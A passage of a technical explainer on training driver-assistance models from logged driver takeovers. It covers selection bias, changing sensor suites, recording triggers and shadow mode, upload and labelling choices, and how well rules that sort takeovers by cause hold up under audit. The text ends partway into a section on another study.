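# Training driver-assistance models on logged driver takeovers: selection bias and sensor changes

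## Takeovers, fleet logs and learned perception

Millions of cars can stay in their lane and keep a distance from the car ahead, but a driver must watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake. At each takeover, the car can save what its sensors recorded just before and after. Carmakers collect these recordings from customers' cars (the fleet log) and use them to retrain the neural networks that detect other road users and plan the car's path. The recordings are attractive training material because they come from real roads and some show situations at the limits of what the system can handle. They are hard to use well, partly because the log is a biased sample of driving and partly because the cameras, radars and lidars (laser range-finders) that produce the recordings change.

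### Supervised driver assistance

SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the scale of driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2, the car controls both speed and steering while the driver supervises. Level 2 systems usually combine adaptive cruise control, which maintains a speed and a gap to the vehicle ahead, with lane centring, which follows the lane markings, according to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*.

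Officially, a driver using assistance features still has the whole job of driving. The chart of the levels in SAE Update (2022) states, "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", even if the driver's feet are off the pedals. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, likewise states that Level 2 requires a driver who stays fully engaged in the driving task at all times. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving such systems, explains that they are not designed to handle every situation, so the driver must handle the rest.

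According to the introduction to the UN rules, the better the system works, the more its driver is also likely to trust it and the less closely the driver watches. Monitoring equipment can check for hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, but it cannot yet assess directly whether the driver is paying attention. This should concern anyone who trains on takeovers, because they rely on drivers to detect failures, and drivers may well get worse at this as failures become rarer.

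Level 2 now covers a wide range of products. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a newer class, sometimes called "L2++", that does most of the driving through a city to a chosen destination. The human still supervises and is responsible.

### Takeover and disengagement

A takeover occurs when a driver resumes control by braking, steering, accelerating or using a switch, either while the assistance is on or after it switches itself off. A disengagement is the recorded change of the system from on to off, whatever the cause. The two usually occur together, and many datasets treat them as the same event, which makes it hard to tell whether the driver or the system acted first.

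In *ADAS-TO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) assembled 15,659 clips from the cars of 327 drivers, using a windscreen-mounted device that runs openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. They counted an event whenever the assistance had been on for at least a second and then stayed off for at least a second. The first input was the brake in 39.6% of events, steering in 25.3%, the accelerator in 13.5% and several inputs at once in 7.9%. The remaining 13.7% showed no driver input, and the researchers labelled them as system-initiated. Some of these may still be ordinary takeovers, because pressing the cancel button doesn't register as a pedal or steering input.

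Using a larger edition of the dataset, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, found that when drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds. Pressing the accelerator ends the assistance in some cars but only overrides it briefly in others. A takeover of the second kind involves no disengagement, so a recorder triggered by the on-to-off change will miss it.

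(The legal vocabulary is a trap here. UNECE uses "driver override" for a temporary intervention through the controls, and "driver disengagement" for the system's judgement that the driver is currently unable to supervise. An engineer and an approval authority can therefore use nearly the same word for opposite halves of the car.)

### Separate perception and end-to-end models

How a carmaker can use a takeover depends on the kind of model it wants to improve. In the older design, the software works in stages. Learned perception, the neural-network part, turns sensor data into objects, lanes and free space, and might report a stationary van 150 metres ahead in the car's lane. A prediction stage estimates where everything will move over the next few seconds, a planning stage chooses a path, and a control stage turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers can inspect what passes between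 the stages and replace one stage without changing the others. To train the perception stage in the usual way, they need labelled examples, such as images in which someone has drawn a box around each vehicle, but takeover clips don't come with these labels.

An end-to-end model is a network, perception included, that is trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path. Training uses the error in the final output to adjust every layer, back to those that process the raw images. Developers commonly first train the network to copy competent human driving, then refine it with rewards for safe and smooth behaviour. A takeover looks far more useful in this setting, because the driver's path after the intervention can serve as an example to copy. Nebot and Berrio Perez count interventions among the "weak" training signals, which spare a company from labelling every frame by hand, and report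 that Tesla used them to train the end-to-end version of its system released in 2024.

The distinction between the two kinds is less clear in practice. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked with an end-to-end model running in production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The model merges seven camera views and lidar data into one overhead representation of the scene, from which separate output branches detect objects, predict motion, draw a map and plan a path. Perception is therefore part of the model, but engineers can still inspect the list of detected objects. The team retrained only the planning part on takeovers and froze the rest. A planner retrained this way might learn to brake for an obstacle that the detection branch missed, but only if the frozen layers carry some information about that obstacle.

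### One takeover, from the road to a new model

In an invented example, a car is following another at 110 km/h on a motorway at dusk, with the assistance on. The car in front changes lanes, revealing a broken-down, unlit delivery van in the lane 150 metres ahead. At 110 km/h, the car would cover that distance in about five seconds. The perception network misses the van, so the planner receives input showing an empty lane and maintains the car's speed. The driver sees the van, brakes hard and stops behind it.

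Pressing the brake pedal switches the assistance off, which sets off a trigger, a rule in the car that decides which stretches of driving to save. The car then saves the seconds before and after the takeover. The clips used by Wang and colleagues cover ten seconds each way, while the cars used by Ren and colleagues save thirty each way, with the sensor data, the model's output and the driver's correction. The data from after the takeover is worth keeping because, in the braking cases that Wang and Zhou studied, the average time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after the system had switched off.

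The car may then upload the clip, but bandwidth costs money, so not every clip is sent. The electric-car maker Rivian, for example, describes a recorder that selects "important, interesting events" and sends only those. Some makers also find more moments worth saving by using shadow mode, in which a model runs in customers' cars without controlling them.

At the company, a person or a program has to decide what went wrong. In a good case, a reviewer sees the van in the video and finds that it is missing from the model's list of objects. The reviewer labels the clip as a missed stationary vehicle and draws the box that the perception network should have produced. Engineers add the clip to a training set with many others, then train and test a new model, which the company sends to the fleet over the air. If the update works, the new model detects the next broken-down van.

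### What the takeover leaves open

The story is easy to follow because its first paragraph gives the cause, which a real log doesn't record. A log contains only the actions of the driver and the car and the outputs of the sensors and the model. The driver could have braked just as hard if the network had detected the van but the planner had responded too late, or if the system was about to brake and the driver didn't wait. A takeover therefore points to a possible perception error but doesn't show whether one occurred.

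The same difficulty arises more generally in robotics. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot gripper that closes without securing a cup, and notes that the event "records an outcome, not its cause". The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been poor, or the hand may have moved late.

For the van, the closest public evidence comes from Wang and Zhou, who reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers by hand. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those 323 (about 30%), that vehicle was clearly visible in the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the logged signals. The recordings cannot separate a sensor fault from one in the tracking software or the controller, so Wang and Zhou decline to call these cases perception failures, although quite possibly many of them were. Factory systems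 account for about two-thirds of the clips in the dataset, and the recorder could not access the target that a factory system had selected internally.

A carmaker with its own logs is better placed because it can save its model's output. It still needs independent evidence that the van existed, because the logged object list would contain no van whether the model missed it or the road was empty.

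Most takeovers happen for routine reasons, such as turning, changing lanes or stopping at a red light that the system does not handle. After Wang and Zhou removed these cases and those with unclear road context, 6,206 of 16,446 clips remained. In the earlier edition, Wang and colleagues looked for dangerous takeovers by keeping clips with a time to collision below 3 seconds or a following gap below 0.8 seconds. They found 285, less than 2% of the total. Both measures require a lead vehicle that appears in the car's signals, so the filter could not detect danger from a van missing from those signals.

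### Selection bias, blind spots and sensor suites

Selection bias is the error that arises when the chance of being in the data depends on the thing being studied. Suppose a landlord uses tenants' phone calls to learn what kinds of leaks his building has. Tenants report burst pipes within minutes, but they don't notice a slow leak behind a wall for years, and nobody reports a leak in an empty flat. The landlord concludes that his building suffers mainly from burst pipes, and more years of calls will only make him more confident.

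Takeover logs are a filtered sample of the same sort. The stopped van enters the log only if the assistance was on, the driver noticed the van and acted, and the car saved the clip and sent it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes that such a log would miss. On two American motorways at night in 2024, Ford cars with the hands-free system on struck stationary vehicles at over 70 mph, moments after the car ahead had swerved clear. Three people died. Investigators found no record of braking or steering, by driver or system, before either impact, so there was no takeover to log. Ford's data-collection programmes also do not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, and NHTSA warns that makers of Level 2 cars may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts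 them. A model trained on takeovers therefore learns from the vans that drivers saw. Vans that drivers tend to miss are scarcer in the log, and when a driver does miss one, the car has no human backup. The size of this gap cannot be measured from the log alone, because that requires an estimate of each event's chance of being logged.

The second problem is that the takeovers were filtered through one generation of hardware. A car's sensor suite is its set of cameras, radars and lidars, with their positions, resolution and image processing. Suites differ a great deal. Nebot and Berrio Perez contrast Rivian's current design, which has eleven cameras, five radars and a forward-facing lidar, with Tesla's, which relies on cameras alone. Even within the single fleet of Ren and colleagues, some cars have one lidar and others have two. The suite helps to determine a model's blind spots, which are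 classes of situations in which the model errs systematically without any warning sign, such as unlit stationary vehicles at dusk. Suppose the maker of the car in the example fits a better camera and adds a lidar. The new car may detect broken-down vans without trouble, in which case the log is full of examples of a failure the new car doesn't have. The new car may also have a failure of its own, perhaps in heavy spray, for which the log contains no takeovers because no customer has yet driven it in the rain. Engineers can partly correct for the change of camera by converting the old images. Conversion cannot supply the missing events, since the old sensors also influenced which mistakes the old model made, and so which moments drivers had reason to correct.

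## Deciding which events the car records and sends

The contents of a takeover log depend on the carmaker's rules as well as the car's sensors. Engineers define what counts as a takeover, choose what else should start the recorder, set the length of a clip, and decide which clips to upload, keep and label. These rules apply in sequence, so a moment dropped at one step is missing from all later steps. Most of the rules have a sensible purpose, usually to reduce noise or cost, but anyone who uses the log without knowing them can easily mistake their effects for facts about driving.

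### Defining an event

For ADAS-TO, Wang and colleagues read two flags from each recording, one for openpilot and one for the factory system, and counted assistance as on if either flag was on. They required assistance to be on for at least one second before a takeover and off for at least one second after it. They also merged flickers shorter than half a second so that a noisy signal would not produce false takeovers.

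Some real takeovers fail this test. The car records no event when a driver switches the system on, feels the car pull towards the kerb and grabs the wheel within a second. It also records no event when a driver cancels the assistance and switches it straight back on.

Another loss, perhaps a larger one, comes from accelerator presses that override the assistance without switching it off. Drivers have reason to press the pedal when the car brakes for something that isn't there, such as a shadow on the road. In cars that work this way, a log that records only switch-offs probably contains too few false detections relative to missed objects. An engineer can fix this by treating every accelerator press while the assistance is on as an event, but the car will then also save many clips of drivers who were merely impatient.

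Steering raises a similar problem because cars respond to it differently. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) summarises the regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which combined cruise control with a steering function called Autosteer. When a driver turned the wheel, Autosteer switched off. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested suspended lane centring and then resumed it automatically. The same steering input could therefore cause a lasting disengagement in a Tesla but only a brief pause in another car.

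A Tesla's cruise control could also stay on after Autosteer had turned off. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and placed 111 in a category where the driver seemed to have switched off Autosteer inadvertently while cruise control stayed on. If assistance counts as on while either function is active, these cases would not count as disengagements. It is safer to log speed control and steering control as separate states and derive the events afterwards.

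Event definitions also have to specify how long after a disengagement the system still counts as involved. Reuters (2026) reports that Tesla's published safety statistics include a crash if Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's most capable driver-assistance system, was on or had switched off within the previous five seconds. The US government requires carmakers to report crashes up to 30 seconds after the switch-off. These rules are for counting crashes, but a training log needs a similar cut-off if engineers want to link a takeover to the collision that followed it.

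### Choosing the triggers

A car may save a clip for reasons other than a takeover. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, distinguish several kinds of trigger. A rule-based trigger applies a fixed condition, such as a limit on deceleration, to a raw signal. A semantic trigger looks for recognisable content, such as a tunnel, in the output of a neural network. An error-based trigger, the kind used in shadow mode, fires when observed behaviour differs from expected behaviour.

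The following table applies four common triggers to the unlit van from the earlier example.

| Trigger | Saves a clip when | Misses the van if |
|---|---|---|
| Driver override | the driver brakes, steers or accelerates against the system | the driver doesn't see the van either |
| Hard braking | deceleration passes a set limit | the driver brakes early and gently, or swerves |
| Sensor disagreement | one sensor's data show an object and another's do not | the software finds no van in any sensor's data |
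| Shadow-mode disagreement | a second model's output differs from the active model's or from the driver's behaviour | both models miss the van and the driver does nothing |

Sensor disagreement and shadow mode usefully supplement takeovers because they can catch failures that the driver never noticed. The record is still far from complete, because two models trained on much the same data may well have the same blind spots and agree that the road is empty when it isn't.

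Even a simple rule for detecting events needs testing on every car model. For *DriveDNA*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) collected 975 hours of human driving with windscreen-mounted recorders and wrote rules to find six kinds of manoeuvre. Five annotators then checked the results against the video. The rules were right for 99.6% of the sampled decelerations but only 61.2% of the lane-change candidates. On several Ford models, the lane-tracking signal drifted sideways when the car had not, so the lane-change rule did far worse on them than on the rest of the fleet. These percentages reflect false alarms but not missed lane changes. The team applied its rules after the drives, but a trigger in the car would be just as vulnerable to a bad signal and would also use bandwidth to send the false detections.

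The recorders could read the brake in only 57% of drives and the accelerator in only 40%. A carmaker should be able to read these signals in many more drives of its own cars, but it still has to check that each signal means the same thing on every platform.

Fixed triggers have a further weakness, which is that they take no account of what the company already has. A rule that saves red-light takeovers will save the ten-thousandth as readily as the first. Reis and colleagues propose a feedback loop instead. The car holds a compact summary of the dataset so far, θ̂, and a target for what the dataset should look like, θ*. For each new moment with features z, it computes a value

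ψ = V(θ̂, θ*, z),

which estimates how far this moment would move the dataset towards the target. A second function, u = F(ψ), turns the value into a decision, with 1 for save and 0 for discard, and the car then updates its summary. With many red lights and few unlit vans in the dataset, another red light would have a low value and another van a high one.

The proposal is attractive, but Reis and colleagues leave its validation in real driving to future work. It also makes the chance of saving a given moment depend on what the fleet saved earlier. An unlit van might have a high chance of being saved in January and a low one in June, after the company has collected enough examples, and someone reading the log could mistake the drop in clips for a drop in breakdowns. Fixed triggers create a milder version of this problem whenever engineers edit them. A carmaker should therefore save the trigger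 version with each clip and count how often each trigger fired, including the times when the car sent nothing.

### Shadow mode in Tesla's 2021 data loop

In a 2021 conference talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described how the company used triggers and shadow mode to train a camera-only perception network. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* (2021) reports that the fleet had 221 hand-written triggers. Some detected disagreement between two cameras, or between the cameras and the radar, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021). Others detected scenes that engineers expected to be difficult, such as the entrance to a tunnel or a car with objects on its roof. The team took four months to develop the triggers.

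In each round, Tesla installed the new network in customers' cars in shadow mode and compared its output with that of the older network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. The triggers picked out errors, inconsistencies and special scenes. Staff corrected the labels, turned wrong predictions into tests, added similar examples to the dataset and retrained the network. After seven rounds, the dataset held one million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects.

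A disagreement in such a loop shows only that someone should review the clip. Karpathy said that the radar was by then starting to "contribute noise", so the camera was presumably right in some of its disagreements with the radar. Shadow mode also cannot show what would have happened if the car had followed the shadow model's plan. Suppose the shadow model plans to brake for the van at 120 metres, while the active system drives on until the driver brakes at 80. The engineers learn that the shadow model reacted earlier, but not whether it would have stopped smoothly.

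Tesla was removing the radar from its new cars at the time. A carmaker that drops a sensor loses that sensor's data and also any trigger that relies on it, such as one that fires when camera and radar disagree. The older cars can still supply these disagreements, but they have older cameras, and there are fewer of these cars every year.

An audience member asked whether Tesla could generate its triggers automatically. Karpathy thought this would be very hard, because general triggers would not represent the network's actual errors, and a person had to intuit that tunnels would be a problem. His answer implies that the 221 triggers covered the failures Tesla's engineers had thought of, plus any others that the general comparisons caught.

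That list is now out of date, since Tesla has moved to an end-to-end model. Ren and colleagues describe a more recent and much simpler arrangement in a Chinese fleet, where each takeover by a driver or a safety tester automatically saves a recording. One of the paper's corresponding authors lists an address at the carmaker Changan. Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the raw takeover logs, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. Braking, traffic signals and everything else made up the remaining 8.4%. Such a log contains many examples of what drivers object to, which for a city system is often the route or the choice of lane. An engineer who wants examples of missed obstacles would have to add other triggers.

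### Setting the recording window

To save the seconds before a takeover, a car has to hold the latest sensor data in temporary memory and continually overwrite the oldest part, because it cannot detect a takeover until it happens. Saving more seconds therefore takes more memory in every car and more bandwidth for every clip.

Wang and colleagues chose to record ten seconds before and after each takeover. They wanted to show the normal driving beforehand and the driver settling into control, while keeping the clips small enough to review and train on. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 300 metres in ten seconds, so the window is long enough to include the van that appeared 150 metres ahead. In the thirty seconds that Ren and colleagues chose, it travels about 900 metres.

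The longer window makes sense for a city system with many navigation takeovers. If a car needs to be in the right-hand lane for a turn, its mistake may be failing to change lanes twenty seconds before the driver takes over. A ten-second clip would begin with the car already stuck in the wrong lane, so a model trained on it could learn only how to recover from being there.

NHTSA had enough data on 109 crashes in which a Tesla hit something in its path to estimate when an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard. In 19 of them, this was at least ten seconds before impact. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked within the last second before impact or did not brake. A clip that starts ten seconds before such late braking may open with the hazard already in view, in which case engineers cannot tell from the clip when the network should first have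 detected it.

The clip also has to continue for some time after the driver takes control if it is to be used with the training method of Ren and colleagues. That method moves the driver's correction earlier in time, and then needs the car's later positions to complete a six-second path.

Carmakers also have to decide which sensor data to save. ADAS-TO contains one forward-facing video and the signals from the car's internal network. These are enough to study braking behind another vehicle, but they can hardly explain why a driver refused a lane change, since the reason may have been a motorcycle alongside. The logs of Ren and colleagues include synchronised camera and lidar data. A team that expects to retrain its perception model needs the full set of sensor data, preferably with images as close as possible to those the model received.

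### Getting the data off the car

Few companies upload everything at full quality. The recorders used for DriveDNA produce a compact log for nearly every drive and a full-rate log for some. The type of log available for a drive was related to the recorder's firmware and the vehicle platform, so log quality was correlated with the type of car.

In an early pilot, the DriveDNA team used whichever tier was available. It then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to guess the tier from an embedding, the list of numbers a neural network uses to summarise a stretch of driving. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.607, meaning that, given one stretch from each tier, it ranked them correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mixing tiers also left more information about the model of car in the embedding. When the team decoded every drive again from the compact tier at ten samples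 a second, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.500, the same as guessing.

DriveDNA contains only human driving, so the size of the effect in takeover logs is unknown, but the mechanism would be the same. If a carmaker uploads takeovers at full rate and ordinary driving in compact form, a network trained to tell risky moments from safe ones might learn to recognise the file format, and so score highly in the laboratory but be useless on the road.

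Uniform decoding loses timing detail. Samples in the compact tier are 0.1 seconds apart, so the 0.08-second lead that Wang and Zhou measured could fall between two of them, and a compact log will often be too coarse to show who acted first. Nearly two-thirds of the clips in ADAS-TO come at this lower rate, and Wang and colleagues advise anyone measuring timing to report how much the result depends on the sampling rate. It is probably best to train on a common format and keep the full-rate version for studying the order of events.

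The car also needs a working connection. NHTSA's investigation shows how much a company can miss, though it concerned crash reports, not uploads for training. Tesla received crash data only if the car had mobile coverage and its antenna still worked after the crash. Even then, it largely received data only for crashes with a pyrotechnic deployment, in which an airbag, a seat-belt pre-tensioner or the pedestrian-protection mechanism in the bonnet fired. For comparison, NHTSA cited 2021 data showing that only 18% of police-reported crashes in the US involved an airbag deployment. The 18% is not Tesla's own reporting rate, since a pre-tensioner can fire without an airbag. NHTSA also found crashes with Autopilot on that Tesla had not learned of through telematics, the data link between car and company.

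Most of the other makers that NHTSA questioned learned of crashes mainly from customers' claims. Comparing raw crash counts would therefore have penalised Tesla for its better reporting, and NHTSA did not rely on such a comparison.

None of this measures how many training clips fail to arrive. An undamaged car can presumably wait for a connection and send its clip later, so the clips most at risk are those from crashes severe enough to destroy the equipment that sends them. A company that studies only its uploads would never notice that these clips were missing.

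### Keeping and discarding clips

The company has reasons to delete some clips after receiving them. Reis and colleagues cite ISO/PAS 8800, a standard on AI in road vehicles, which states that driving data become outdated as new kinds of vehicle appear and that old data may not suit a car with a different sensor setup or calibration. These are reasons to delete recordings from the previous generation of hardware, but those recordings are the only evidence of how the old system failed, and the company will want them to work out whether the new sensors have fixed those failures.

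Quality checks also discard clips. Ren and colleagues removed samples with missing sensor data or broken trajectories, which left 11,162 takeover segments and about four million frames. This is reasonable for a training set, but missing data may be the reason for a takeover. One former Tesla employee told Reuters about a project that began after light reflected from a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut down FSD. If a fault like this interrupts the camera's recording, a check for complete data will remove the clip. Engineers should at least count the rejected clips by cause and sensor before discarding them.

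Rejected events can help train better detectors. The DriveDNA team kept the 14,152 lane-change candidates that its reviewers had rejected and released them as labelled counterexamples. A carmaker could do the same with false alarms from its triggers.

The information attached to a clip also needs to be kept. ADAS-TO covers more than six years of recordings. Openpilot changed a great deal in that time, and Wang and colleagues stored the software version with every route. Without it, nobody could tell whether a type of takeover had become rarer because the software improved or because the drivers had changed.

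### Choosing what people label

People can label only a fraction of the data a large fleet sends, so someone has to choose what to label. For a May 2026 report, Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla labellers and a former self-driving engineer. The report describes in unusual detail how Tesla made this choice.

According to these accounts, public demonstrations took up a lot of labelling time. Before Tesla presented its Cybercab at a film studio in October 2024, staff drove prototypes along the planned route every night for weeks, and labellers spent hundreds of hours annotating kerbs and road markings in the video. Tesla also filmed the streets of its Austin robotaxi service area for months before the service opened in June 2025, and labellers annotated that video too. Three employees said that the labelling staff in Utah doubled to about 300 in the six months before the launch and worked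 mainly on Austin.

Most of this video was filmed deliberately, not recorded during customers' takeovers, but labeling it took time from the people who also labeled the takeovers. A difficult junction in Austin was far more likely to be labeled carefully than a similar one in a city without a launch date. A model trained on these labels may do well in Austin for reasons that don't apply elsewhere, and testing it on the same streets would overstate how well it works in general.

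Publicity shaped the work in other ways. Four former employees said that managers often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts, including one on railway crossings after reports that Teslas had failed to stop at them. A public complaint is a good reason to investigate a failure, but a poor guide to how common it is, because some mistakes make more striking videos than others. Speeding, by contrast, received little attention. Five employees said that clips regularly showed FSD speeding, but that engineers and others higher up treated it as a low priority. The car had recorded the speeding and sent the clips, but the information was lost at the labelling stage.

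Near-misses with pedestrians went to a separate team in Palo Alto whose members had special permission to view the footage. Two employees recalled clips in which the driver took over at the last second because FSD had not recognised someone on a crossing. Such takeovers are among the most valuable a fleet can supply for retraining perception. The restriction may have been justified, given what the clips showed, but it meant that most labellers did not know how often such failures occurred.

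The evidence is limited because Reuters did not see the videos, Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions, and each labeller saw only the clips that managers had assigned. Still, several people described the same pattern of shifting priorities, and other companies with a launch date to meet probably behave similarly. A reviewer judging a labelled set should ask the company whether it chose each clip at random, because of a particular trigger, for a planned route or after a complaint. The reason will be very difficult to reconstruct if nobody recorded it at the time.

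## Sorting takeovers by cause

Once a clip reaches the company, someone has to decide why the driver took over. Drivers often take over when the system has made no mistake, so a takeover is a noisy label for one. They do it to park, to leave the planned route, to go a little faster, or because a lorry alongside makes them nervous. Sometimes they knock the wheel by accident. Many of these takeovers look the same in the log as a driver avoiding a crash.

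The driver's reason for taking over is also separate from any error the system made. For example, a driver may take over to leave the motorway without knowing that the car had failed to detect a van just past the exit. A label that records only the reason or only the error will mislead anyone who needs the other.

### Asking the driver

The most direct way to sort takeovers by cause is to ask the drivers. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) gave Porsche employees a test car for a week of commuting in south-western Germany. After each intervention, the driver handed control back to the system and recorded a voice note describing the input, the situation, the reason and the behaviour they had wanted. The final dataset covers 17 drivers, 4,334 km and 3,335 interventions, or one every 1.7 minutes.

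The system controlled only speed (Level 1). It used a map to slow for bends and speed limits, and radar and a camera to follow other cars. The count covers more than takeovers because it includes changes to the set speed, which leave the system in control.

With each driver weighted equally, 53.7% of interventions came from personal preference, such as wanting to drive slightly above the limit or take a roundabout faster. Another 27.7% came from traffic situations the system was not designed to handle, mostly giving way and stopping at red lights. Wrong input data caused 12.3%. The rest were accidental, unexplained or miscellaneous.

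Errors in detecting or tracking the vehicle ahead made up 7.0% of interventions, and in a little under half of these the system had not detected the vehicle at all. About 3% of interventions therefore concerned a missed vehicle, and treating every clip in this log as a missed object would mislabel the rest. The 3% figure would be different for a system that also steers, or for city driving, but driver preference is likely to be a large category wherever drivers can intervene without penalty.

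Preferences also varied widely between drivers. Six of the 17 made over 80% of the interventions that delayed slowing down for a lower speed limit. A planner trained on those clips would mostly learn the habits of those six commuters. Schwager and colleagues suggest adapting the system to each driver instead.

Drivers can say in a voice note why they took over, but not necessarily which component failed. When the car had the wrong speed limit, the researchers often could not tell whether the map or the sign recognition was at fault. Also, few customers would record a note every 1.7 minutes.

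### Separating planned from forced takeovers

Wang and colleagues inferred the causes of the takeovers in ADAS-TO from the recordings, because the dataset has no voice notes. Its 15,659 clips come from 163 car models across 22 brands, and 84.2% of the routes with GPS data were in North America. The factory system alone was on in about 63% of clips, openpilot's speed control alone in 16%, and both in 19%. The median speed at takeover was 53 km/h, and fewer than one clip in ten began at 100 km/h or more. A few drivers supplied a large share of the clips.

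The researchers began by sorting the takeovers by the control the driver used first, taking the earliest input between 0.2 seconds before the switch-off and 0.5 seconds after it. This gave the shares reported earlier, with the brake first in about 40% of clips. The first control used doesn't identify the cause of a takeover, because a driver brakes for both a red light and an unlit van.

To help identify why drivers took over, the researchers wrote a cascade of seven rules, which are applied to each clip in a fixed order. Each rule checks for signs that the driver meant to end the assistance anyway, such as a turn, a lane change, a roundabout, a traffic light, a stop sign or a stop for comfort. The rules use the driver's actions after the takeover, including indicator use, steering and speed, and conditions before it, such as a sharp bend or low confidence in the lane markings. If a rule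 matches, the clip gets the label "Ego", meaning planned, and skips the remaining rules. If no rule matches, it gets the label "Non-ego", meaning forced.

"Forced" is therefore the default label. The researchers intended it for takeovers in which the car was closing on another vehicle, had lost the lane markings or had switched itself off. It will also cover takeovers by nervous drivers, accidental knocks of the steering wheel and anything else the rules don't recognise. Labelling a forced takeover as planned is worse for training. If the driver in the earlier example indicates and pulls into the next lane to avoid the van, a rule that looks for lane changes may well label the clip as planned.

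### What the audit can and cannot measure

Four experts checked the rules on 500 clips, using the video and the car's signals. They decided whether a deliberate manoeuvre followed each takeover, settling most clips by majority vote and discussing the ties. The rules matched their decisions on 420 clips (84%). Most mismatches were borderline cases, such as a lane change that seemed to be a reaction to traffic.

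The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Experts: planned | Experts: forced |
|---|---|---|
| Rules: planned | 238 | 26 |
| Rules: forced | 54 | 182 |

(Wang and colleagues describe the sample as 250 clips from each predicted class, while their percentages imply 264 and 236. The difference is too small to matter here.)

Precision is the share of clips with a given label that are labeled correctly. For forced takeovers, it is 182 out of 236, or 77.1%. Recall is the share of clips in a category that receive the correct label. For forced takeovers, it is 182 out of 208, or 87.5%.

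The precision figure can reasonably describe the whole dataset because it depends only on clips that the rules labelled as forced. Recall also depends on how many forced takeovers the rules labelled as planned, so the recall figure doesn't generalise in the same way: the researchers chose roughly equal numbers of clips from the two predicted classes, regardless of how common each class was. If the rules label most of the dataset as planned, each of the 26 missed clips represents many more missed clips than it would if the classes were equal in size.

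Reweighting corrects for this. Let w be the share of the whole dataset that the rules label as forced, p_F the precision for forced takeovers and p_P the precision for planned ones. The recall for forced takeovers across the dataset is then

R = w·p_F / [w·p_F + (1 − w)(1 − p_P)].

With p_F = 0.771 and p_P = 0.902, recall is 89% if the rules label half the dataset as forced, 77% if they label 30%, and only 47% if they label 10%. At 10%, overall accuracy would rise to 89% even though the rules missed more than half of the forced takeovers. Wang and colleagues do not report w, the share labeled as forced, so recall across the whole dataset is unknown. They also chose the audit clips to span many vehicle platforms, so the precision figures may need adjusting too if the rules work better on some cars than on others.

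Reweighting cannot recover the drivers' reasons from the experts' judgements, because the experts saw much the same evidence that the rules used and nobody asked the drivers why they took over.

### The 285 critical clips

Wang and colleagues then used time to collision and headway (the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed) to look for takeovers in which a crash was close. They could calculate both for the 5,543 clips in which the car was tracking a vehicle more than 2 metres ahead and closing on it at more than 0.5 metres per second.

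The time to collision was below 3 seconds in 173 clips, and the headway was below 0.8 seconds in 127. Fifteen clips met both conditions, so 285 clips, or 1.8% of the dataset, met at least one. The typical takeover was far from an emergency, with a median time to collision of 14.9 seconds and a median headway of 2.3 seconds.

The 1.8% figure excludes some takeovers that followed a dangerous error. Both measures depend on a tracked vehicle ahead, so they miss a car drifting towards oncoming traffic or steering at a barrier. The researchers deliberately left out these lateral errors because the danger of a drift depends on what is beside the car. At the median takeover, the car was only 16 cm from the centre of its lane, but the few large deviations could include some of the most serious failures. The thresholds also miss pedestrians, crossing traffic and a car that follows another too closely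 at a steady speed.

They also partly measure how late the driver reacted. Suppose the car in the earlier example is tracking the van but fails to brake for it at 110 km/h. If the driver brakes 80 metres away, the time to collision is 2.6 seconds and the clip counts as critical. If a more alert driver brakes at 120 metres, the time to collision is 3.9 seconds and the clip does not count, even though the system made the same mistake. A company that keeps only critical clips will discard many failures that good drivers caught early, and these clips may be better training examples because they show a safe response.

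To identify the hazard in each critical clip, the researchers used a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. They gave it three still frames, taken five, three and one seconds before the driver's first input, along with the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the two risk measures. The model generated three descriptions of each clip, with some randomness in its output, and a final run combined them into one set of labels.

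By these labels, other traffic was the main hazard in 78.2% of the critical clips, poor road markings or roadworks in 13.3%, and conditions such as glare, darkness or wet roads in 8.4%. The large share for traffic is to be expected, because the filter had already required a vehicle ahead. Repeating the question makes the labels more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because a model can make the same mistake all three times. Wang and colleagues report no human check of these labels. Even when a label correctly identifies a visible hazard, it doesn't establish that the system failed to handle it.

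### Searching for a cause in the surrounding traffic

In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a different test, designed for a planner that learns by trial and error from rewards (reinforcement learning). They worked with disengagements from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt representative cases in a simulator. They assume that the planner usually fails when another road user does something that was rare in training.

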